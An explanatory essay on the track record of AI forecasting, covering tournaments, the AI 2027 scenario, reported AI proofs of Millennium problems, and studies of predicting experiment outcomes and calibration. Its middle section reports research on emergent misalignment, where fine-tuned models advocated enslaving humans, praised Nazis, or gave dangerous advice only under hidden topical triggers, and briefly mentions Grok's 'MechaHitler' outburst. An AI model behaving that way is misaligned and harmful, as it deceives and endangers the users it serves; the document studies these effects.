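Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such algorithms. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate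 than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

Assuming no change is still not a good way to forecast AI, because that rule would have missed all four results in the table. Expecting little to happen worked well on most of the 38 questions but poorly on the benchmark questions.

The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views about catastrophe to trust. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so good forecasters were about as likely to be worried as bad ones.

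The tournament's record therefore gives us little reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, but they didn't necessarily underestimate its danger. The chance of extinction also depends on what a very capable AI would try to do and whether people could stop it, and none of the resolved questions tested anyone's judgement about that. This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to extinction.

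### People who expected fast progress

If most experts expected too little of AI, people who expect a great deal might be better forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey on the website AI Digest that provides a partial test. Most of the 421 respondents had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

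The forecasters' median predictions for the end of 2025 were quite good. They expected 40% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the best system scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems on which human experts score 1, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They overestimated performance on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (forecast 88%, result 80.9%) and underestimated it on computer use (forecast 60%, result 72.6%) and cybersecurity (forecast 62%, result 82%).

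These forecasters had an easier task than the tournament's participants because they were looking about one year ahead instead of three. Some of them also answered after OpenAI had announced results for its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were, if anything, slightly less accurate than those who expected them later.

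The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Although they had an unusually high opinion of AI's prospects, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

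Of these tests, RE-Bench is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, because its tasks come from AI research. But the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, so a score above the human baseline doesn't imply that AI can do a researcher's job. Forecasters can predict such a score accurately and still disagree about what it means. Epoch AI notes that some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as everyone else does, but doubt that the scores are good evidence about human-level AI.

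### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a larger group of experts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 highly cited scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, who make predictions every month and explain them in writing. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Most expected much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies did. On average, they gave a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would still be close to its 2025 level and a 23% chance of the rapid progress that company leaders were predicting.

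One of the panel's forecasts soon proved too low. In November and December 2025, the experts predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

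The test is small, though. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and two of those had solved the same problem. A model with a 14% chance of solving any given problem would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty. The record also goes to the best of many models, so one of them was bound to be fairly lucky. Luck could explain some of the gap, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the whole series of low forecasts since 2021.

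### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous mathematical problems, and 25 years later mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports a survey from August and September of that year, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the other six, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

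On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the speed of a smoothly moving fluid can become infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, at a cost of several million dollars. Another model then translated it in 17 hours into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

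A second problem was solved on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

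Even so, the panel's question has not formally resolved, and the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The Clay Institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so it can't recognise the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028. It took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and if it takes as long again, the answer for 2030 will also be no.

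Mayland had noticed the rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast will probably get an excellent score even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline, because he was forecasting what the Clay Institute would do rather than what AI could do.

It's also uncertain whether the Navier–Stokes proof meets the panel's definition of substantial help, which requires five specialists to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper describes the work as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models. The proof also depends heavily on a technique that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed over years without AI. They were one step short, and Martínez-Zoroa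 told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to take that step themselves. A specialist could reasonably think they would eventually have taken it.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had started on the problem after hearing of progress he and Alpöge had made with the same method. OpenAI denied that their work had influenced its proof. This dispute over credit matters little to the forecast, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also relying on AI.

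Even if we ignore the fine print and count the 10% forecast as a miss, one miss doesn't show that the panel was miscalibrated, because about one in ten of a calibrated panel's 10% forecasts should come true. Showing miscalibration would take many such forecasts, with the events happening much more often than 10% of the time. The Riemann proof doesn't count as a second miss, since the question was whether AI would help to solve at least one problem.

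The result does shift the odds between rival forecasters. If one had given the event a 50% chance and another 10%, and we had trusted them equally beforehand, we should now favour the first by five to one, because 50% is five times 10%. That is a substantial shift, but the results of a few well-chosen questions could reverse it.

The experts' written reasons are more revealing than their 10% forecast. The forecast could have been reasonable even though the unlikely event happened, but a claim that current AI can't do this kind of work is refuted when AI does it. One specialist wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but that top mathematicians would find those results very easy. The Navier–Stokes proof did build on a known technique, but top mathematicians hadn't managed to finish it. Another expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that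 AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of them 15 months later.

Experts who gave high probabilities were partly wrong too. Many of them relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was within a year and a half of solving one of the problems. A different company solved it about 20 months after his statement.

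Members of the public forecasting on Metaculus were no better prepared. In November 2025, they gave a 38% probability on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020). On a related question, the median forecast of 21 people for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, 33 years after the actual proof. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody can date, because it depends on a new insight and not on a known amount of work. They wanted such forecasts to have very wide margins of error.

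### Grading *AI 2027*

The forecasts described so far were mostly about single test scores or events. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead gives a month-by-month account of recursive self-improvement. In it, a fictional company uses its AI to speed up AI research, automates all of its programming early in 2027, and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. The scenario includes enough dated numbers for the AI Futures Project to check how closely real events match it.

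*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's first results from checking the AI 2027 scenario against events. For each quantity, it compares the actual change with the change the scenario had predicted by then, and it finds that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The worst miss on a benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

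At 65% of the forecast speed, progress takes about 1.5 times as long. The 21 months from publication to January 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of that year become 51. The events forecast for 2027 would then fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

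When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, they put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. Some of the increase since the previous grading may come from a change in method. They dropped some of the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and SWE-bench had been one of the most disappointing. Their largest numerical error was to greatly overestimate how many Americans would be concerned about AI. They also called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

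The forecasters deserve credit for making checkable predictions and publishing the misses. But they are grading their own work, and the grade depends on choices that someone else might have made differently. In the first review, overall progress was anywhere from 58% to 84% of the predicted pace, depending on how they averaged the results. The verdict that most of the descriptive predictions were on track depends even more on judgment. For example, the scenario predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as some early chatbots' threats and insults to users. In July 2025, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the forecasters weren't sure whether to count this because users had partly provoked it.

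According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), three of the scenario's authors pushed back their estimates for a superhuman AI programmer during 2025, and two of them brought theirs forward again in early 2026. Good forecasters should revise their estimates as evidence comes in, but these changes mean that the scenario was never quite the same as its authors' best guess.

The more serious limitation is that nobody has yet been able to grade the scenario's most important and contested claim, that progress will speed up enormously once AI takes over the research. Until the end of 2026, the scenario looks a lot like fast but ordinary progress, and someone who expected no explosion could have predicted much of it. Stretching the whole timetable by the same factor assumes that the speed-up will still happen, only later. But if AI has been speeding up research less than the scenario's authors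 expected, as they now believe, the feedback may be weaker than in the scenario. In the growth equation, λ − β would then be smaller, and an explosion might be much slower or not happen.

### Underestimates and acceleration

Most recent errors in forecasting AI capability have been underestimates. Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's performance on the tournament's benchmarks and the Olympiad, and on the panel's programming test. AI also solved a Millennium problem sooner than the median expert thought likely. *AI 2027* is the main exception, since it somewhat overestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the panel's members expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier.

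Steady progress can produce underestimates like these, so they don't show that an intelligence explosion is beginning. If AI gains 20 points a year on some scale and forecasters expect it to gain 10, their forecasts will be too low every year. The participants in the 2022 tournament forecast only once, so we can't tell from their errors whether they underrated a steady rate of progress or the rate was rising.

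Repeated forecasts could show whether progress is accelerating. If the same people raised their estimate each year to match the previous year's gain, and the next gain was larger every time, progress would have to be accelerating. The panel could check this because it surveys its members regularly. The check is harder when AI quickly reaches the top scores on benchmarks, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that some tests meant to last for years now reach saturation within months.

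Even proof that AI progress had accelerated would not establish the cause, and neither does OpenAI's loss curve. More chips or a new training method could surprise forecasters without AI having done any of the research.

Experts' recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low, often by a lot, so their expectation of slow progress is a weak reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. A few years of surprisingly high scores don't contradict Thorstad's sceptical argument, though, which is that returns will diminish over a long series of improvements.

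The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts' forecast will look much better than the superforecasters', but we would still need to know whether AI had done most of the work of building AGI.

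## Can experts predict what AI systems will do?

Forecasting how well AI will score on a test mostly requires knowing how quickly scores have been rising. Predicting how a particular system will behave, or how an experiment on it will turn out, is a different skill.

Both sides of the dispute depend on how well the people who build and study AI can predict what it will do. Yudkowsky expects training to give models aims that their makers didn't foresee. In the growth equation, researchers who could tell which ideas will work would waste fewer experiments, so a shortage of chips would slow them down less.

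Accuracy is different from calibration. A researcher who picks the better of two ideas half the time is doing no better than chance, but she is perfectly calibrated if she says each time that she is 50% sure. Most of the studies didn't record how sure people were of their predictions, so we can't tell from them whether those people were overconfident.

### Picking the better idea

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to read descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and say which had worked better. Each pair came from a published paper that had compared the two ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one.

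The 25 researchers worked in groups of five, each on one language-model topic (long texts, alignment, reasoning, agents or efficiency). About two-thirds had published on their topic, and they spent nine minutes on a typical pair. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

Luck matters a good deal with only 45 pairs. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or about 7 percentage points, and a result can easily be two standard errors from the truth, so the researchers' real accuracy on such pairs could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. A panel that is right 80% of the time would almost never get only 22 out of 45, so the result rules out the level of skill many people would expect from specialists, though they may still have a modest amount.

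Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. This system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). Its lead of seven pairs over the researchers is weak evidence that it is better, because the lead is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. But on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, the system scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 without the training did no better than chance. The descriptions must therefore contain clues about which idea will win. The researchers may have missed them, or these 45 pairs may have been unusually hard. Complicated mathematics seems to be one thing that misled the researchers, who often took it as a sign that an idea would work.

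The best researcher on each topic did better, and together these five were right on 60.0% of the pairs. Wen and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because they chose the five by their scores on the same pairs. But if five people each tossed a coin for nine pairs, the highest scorer would get about 69% right on average. The researchers tended to give the same answers, so luck would raise the best score by less, but a score of 60% is still no evidence that any of them had skill.

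The researchers gave a choice and a written reason for each pair, but no probability, so the study can measure their accuracy but not their calibration.

### Agreeing with experts

Individual researchers agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. This is weak evidence that they shared any knowledge, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, since each person's vote counts towards it. Whatever the researchers did share didn't help them pick the winners.

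This is a reason for caution about *TASTE* (August 2026), in which Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with experts about which was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The standard error for the model is about 5 percentage points, so it was probably better than chance, but not by much. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

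These scores measure agreement with experts. If the experts overrate a fashionable method, a judge who also overrates it will score higher than one who rates it accurately. To find out who is right, somebody would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which one made AI safer. So the 77% doesn't show that people can predict which safety research will succeed, and a model that scores 50% might have poor judgement or might just disagree with the experts.

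### AI models as forecasters

AI companies increasingly let agents choose and run experiments, so how well models predict the results also matters. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) started from working programs for eight old machine learning competitions, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to the programs. Five models then saw each change, including the new code, and predicted the score it would produce.

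Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the 269 changes that could be analysed. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time, but its R² was 0.13. This task was easier than the one Wen and colleagues set, because the models proposing the changes had tried to worsen the score in half the cases, and some of those changes were presumably easy to spot.

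Other predictions were wrong. GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps the dog-breed program from fitting its training data too closely, and expected the change to do harm. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop in the score, but the score improved substantially. When trying to improve a program, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time and Kimi K3 only 52%.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much a change will matter. When a change had a large effect, the models had usually predicted a smaller one, but any sensible forecaster with incomplete information will do this. Someone guessing people's heights from their parents' heights, for example, should predict fewer very tall people than there actually are.

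The predictions were somewhat too bold, rather than too timid, if we judge them by how large the real effect was, on average, when a model predicted an effect of a given size. We can work this out by dividing each model's R² by the slope of the line that Bansal and colleagues fitted. For Opus 5.5, this is 0.49 / 0.61, so the real effects were about 80% as large as predicted. For the other four models, they were roughly 60% to 70% as large.

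The models gave a single number for each change, without a range or a probability, so we can't tell whether their confidence matched their accuracy. The results show that AI can help choose which small experiments to run. But Bansal and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same predictions, so we don't know whether AI chooses better than a human researcher. Because each experiment took less than 15 minutes, the results may not carry over to training a large language model.

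### Bad code and bad advice

In a well-known study published in February 2025, researchers failed to foresee what a model would do. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they discovered the effect by accident.

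The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected. They were interested in how well models can describe themselves, so they asked it to rate the security of its code, and it gave a score of 15 out of 100. It then rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, which made them wonder whether something else had changed. It still refused to give them a recipe for napalm. But when they asked harmless questions about its wishes or what to do when bored, its answers sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for the Nazis or advice that could kill someone. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

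Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". In an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans described two comparisons that help to explain it. Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Models trained on conversations where the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching, showed practically none. So the flaws in the code weren't enough to produce the effect. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

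Before publishing, Evans's team asked some people to predict the result without telling them that it was surprising. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called this "a little survey" and said that people hadn't expected what the team found. He also knew of no theory that had predicted it. Asking beforehand was sensible because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. But we can't learn much about calibration from a small informal survey, since surprise alone doesn't distinguish someone who gave the result a 10% chance from someone who had never considered it.

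People failed to foresee how far the effects of the training would spread. The 6,000 examples fit both the rule "write insecure code when asked for code" and the rule "be malicious". Yudkowsky had pointed out this kind of ambiguity to Hibbard with his example of smiles. Betley's experiment is much better evidence for it than the story about tanks, because the experiment really happened and others have reproduced it.

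The result supports only part of Yudkowsky's argument. The model usually gave normal answers, so it wasn't pursuing a coherent aim, and the problem appeared as soon as anyone asked it a few ordinary questions. Yudkowsky expected a dangerous aim to stay hidden until the system was too powerful to correct.

Later experiments by Evans's team are closer to that fear. In the summary of a podcast interview, Qureshi (2026) describes a model trained on a mixture of normal recipes and poisonous seafood recipes. It behaved well on most subjects. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A developer who didn't think to ask about the sea would have concluded that the model was safe.

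### Explanations after the event

OpenAI offered an explanation in June 2025, Quanta Magazine reports. The company said that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it is first trained on, and that training it on a small amount of bad code or bad medical advice can strengthen an immoral one. OpenAI also found that a little more training could reverse the effect. In mid-2026, Evans still considered OpenAI's explanation the leading one. He thought a model could probably imitate a generally bad assistant more easily than one ethical about everything except code, because that second kind rarely appears in its training text. But he told Qureshi that there was still no full explanation.

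Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree. They measured how similar each question was to the bad training data by comparing the patterns of activity that the two produced inside the original model. The more similar the question, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after the bad training. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the malice of the answer averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. A model told to play an evil character showed no such pattern, so Li and colleagues doubt that the training simply switches on an evil character.

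In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before the bad training could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. So the effect is less mysterious than it seemed in 2025. But both groups already knew that the effect existed when they looked for a pattern, and the pattern mainly predicts which questions will get the worst answers. Someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment would also have to foresee that training on bad code could cause malicious answers at all.

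It also isn't clear how common the effect is. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 openly available models and found it consistently in only 2. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small details of the training data can change the result. For instance, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers had different lengths.

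Training on harmless data can also produce similar rates of misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, about the same share as researchers have found after training on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate also depends on which questions researchers ask, which AI model judges the answers and what cutoff they use to count an answer as misaligned.

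This makes it harder to say how badly the people in Evans's survey did. They were wrong about GPT-4o, but if he had asked about the 12 open models instead, those who expected nothing unusual would have been right about most of them.

### Forecasting misalignment before training

Evans ended his 2025 talk by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviour in advance instead of discovering it by accident. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test with more than 5,000 questions. Each question specifies a model, a set of training data and a fault, such as flattery or deception. The task is to estimate the probability that the training will make the fault significantly more common. The researchers then trained the models to see whether each fault did become more common.

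This test measures calibration and *discrimination* separately, which the studies of research ideas couldn't do. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate cases where something happens from cases where it doesn't. Chen and colleagues measured it as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the fault appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

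When Chen and colleagues simply asked leading AI models for a forecast, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system scored 0.80. It used an AI model to read the training data and rate how strongly the data pushed towards bad behaviour, then used a simple formula to combine these ratings with past results. The system was also well calibrated, even though it was tested on new data and stronger models than those it had learned from.

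Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same information that went into the formula. It distinguished riskier cases from safer ones almost as well as the purpose-built system, with a discrimination score of 0.785, but its probabilities were much less accurate. The Brier score measures this accuracy as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a fault that appears as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. Faults appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so predicting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. The purpose-built system scored 0.134, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206, which is worse than predicting 22% every time.

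The results show that researchers can now predict some kinds of misalignment, at least when they know which fault to look for. But the test measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether using the forecasts to remove bad training data improved models' behaviour in open conversation. They compared AI forecasters only with one another, so we don't know how a human expert would have scored. A fault that nobody has thought to name, such as emergent misalignment before 2025, would also be harder to forecast.

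### Programmers who thought they were faster

In 2025, METR tested how well people predict the effects of a tool they use every day. The trial involved 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source software, much of it code they had known for years. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of the trial.

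Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and economists expected a cut of 39%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, so both groups were far too optimistic, as were experts in machine learning. Even after the study, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Even a 2% slowdown would mean that all the forecasts got the direction wrong. The programmers' belief afterwards is perhaps more surprising, because by then they had done the work. They may have misjudged the effect because they did each task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Typing less may also have felt like saving time.

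The programmers gave their forecasts as single percentages, so this is evidence about their accuracy. Without a range or a probability, we can't tell whether they were sure that AI would help or were only making their best guess.

The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR began a new experiment with more programmers in August 2025. METR (2026) said that the results were an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping. Many more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Suppose AI makes half of all programmers twice as fast and has no effect on the rest. If everyone in the first group refuses to work without it, a trial of the others will find no benefit.

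The slowdown is therefore not evidence of how AI affects programmers now. METR has since estimated that help with writing code caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The gap between how much people thought AI helped them and its measured effect may outlast the slowdown, because it came from how people judge their own work. That is a reason to be careful with surveys like the one in which Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Their estimate could be right, but the people in METR's trial also thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

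The refusals also don't show whether AI makes programmers faster. Programmers who won't work without AI may have learned from experience that it speeds them up, or they may just find the work more pleasant with it. Even if they gave speed as their reason, the programmers in the first trial would presumably have said the same.

### Knowing which questions are predictable

Inaccurate predictions are less dangerous when the people making them know they might be wrong. Yudkowsky gives the example of an engineer who keeps traffic off a bridge she isn't sure is safe. There is good evidence that scientists in some other fields know when their predictions are unreliable.

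*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. It asked experts in the relevant specialities, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, to predict the results and to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. The experts were right only about 20% of the time overall, but they were right on about 80% of the questions they rated most feasible and about 5% of those they rated least feasible.

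The 20% isn't comparable with the 48.9% in the study of AI research ideas, because the questions in that study had only two possible answers. Most of the questions here asked for a number or a written answer, which people are unlikely to guess correctly. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would have scored perhaps 10% to 13% overall, so the experts had a little skill.

The experts can't have given many questions the top rating. If they were right on 80% of those questions and at least 5% of the others, giving the top rating to more than a fifth of all questions would have put their overall score above 20%. So they seem to have rarely been sure of their answers, and to have usually been right when they were.

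The experts' ratings show that they could tell which questions they were likely to get right. Sehwag and colleagues call the experts well calibrated, but calibration requires probabilities, and a rating of 5 out of 5 could mean that the expert expected to be right 80% of the time or 99%. Part of the experts' success may come from noticing that a multiple-choice question is easier than one that asks for an exact number. But AI models also did better on the questions that the experts had called feasible, so the ratings reflected something about the questions as well as the experts' own knowledge. The models' own ratings were of little use, because the models were right about 20% of the time whether they called a question feasible or not.

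AI researchers may lack this awareness. A chemist can often recognise an outcome that follows from well-established principles, but AI researchers have few such principles. Scaling laws are one exception, so a researcher has better grounds for predicting a model's loss than its behaviour after training on bad code. People who forecast AI benchmarks on Metaculus also gave ranges that were too narrow, which suggests they underestimated their own ignorance. However, many of them were presumably not researchers, and they were answering a different sort of question.

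The studies of people working with AI can't show whether experts know which of their predictions to trust, because they recorded choices or single estimates and not how sure people were. Sehwag and colleagues did record confidence, but they didn't study AI researchers. The 25 researchers who did no better than chance could still have known which pairs of ideas they understood. Suppose they would have called nine of the 45 pairs predictable and were right on seven of them. With an overall score of 48.9%, they would have been right on 15 of the other 36. A laboratory that followed their advice only on those nine pairs would have done well. But they could also have had the same score while being just as confident about the pairs they got wrong.

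## What evidence would show that expert confidence is deserved

Experts deserve to be confident if the things they call almost certain almost always happen. To check this, we need probabilities from them and a way to score those probabilities. Most studies of AI researchers didn't collect probabilities.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

On the Brier score (the average squared difference between the probability and the result), an 80% forecast adds a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, shows how to split the score into three parts:

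Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate them, we first put together all the forecasts that gave the same probability.

- *Calibration error* is the squared difference between the probability stated in each group and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts.
- *Discrimination* is the squared difference between the share that happened in each group and the share that happened overall, averaged in the same way. It is large if the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones.
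- *Uncertainty* is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the overall share of events that happened. It depends only on the questions.

Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events, and 8 of them happen. Ruth says 80% for ten events, of which seven happen, and 20% for the other ten, of which one happens. Omar divides the events the same way but says 100% and 0%. Petra says 40% for every event.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
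|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Omar | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Petra | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ruth was off by ten percentage points in both groups, so her calibration error is 0.1², or 0.01. In one group 70% of the events happened, and in the other 10% did. Each is 30 points from the overall 40%, so her discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09.

Petra is perfectly calibrated, since she gave every event a 40% chance and exactly 40% of them happened, but she can't help anyone who wants to know which ones. Omar is badly overconfident. Three of the ten events he called certain didn't happen, and one he called impossible did. He still gets a better overall score than Petra, so a good score isn't enough to show that an expert's confidence is deserved, and we also have to look at the calibration error.

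Scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable. Foulley tested a statistical model on 384 Champions League football matches, and its forecasts of home wins and of draws had the same Brier score, 0.185. But draws are less common, so always forecasting the base rate (the overall share) would have scored 0.188 for draws, compared with 0.246 for home wins. The model did 25% better than the base rate on home wins and 1.4% better on draws.

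Petra's method is harder to beat than it looks because it requires knowing in advance that 40% of the events will happen. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* scored four statistical methods for predicting whether repeated experiments would confirm the original results. On 73 psychology studies, all four scored worse than a forecaster would have by knowing the overall success rate in advance and stating it every time.

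Organisers also have to decide how to group the forecasts before they see the results, at least if people can state any probability they like. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) sorted the same forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, into nine, ten and eleven equal ranges and got drastically different pictures of their calibration. Their algorithm chooses the groups automatically, which would also stop anyone from picking the most flattering grouping.

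### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose an expert says she is 90% sure of each of a series of predictions, but only 80% of such predictions really come true. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from an engineering handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for factories checking their share of defective products that also works for forecasts:

*n* = [(1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

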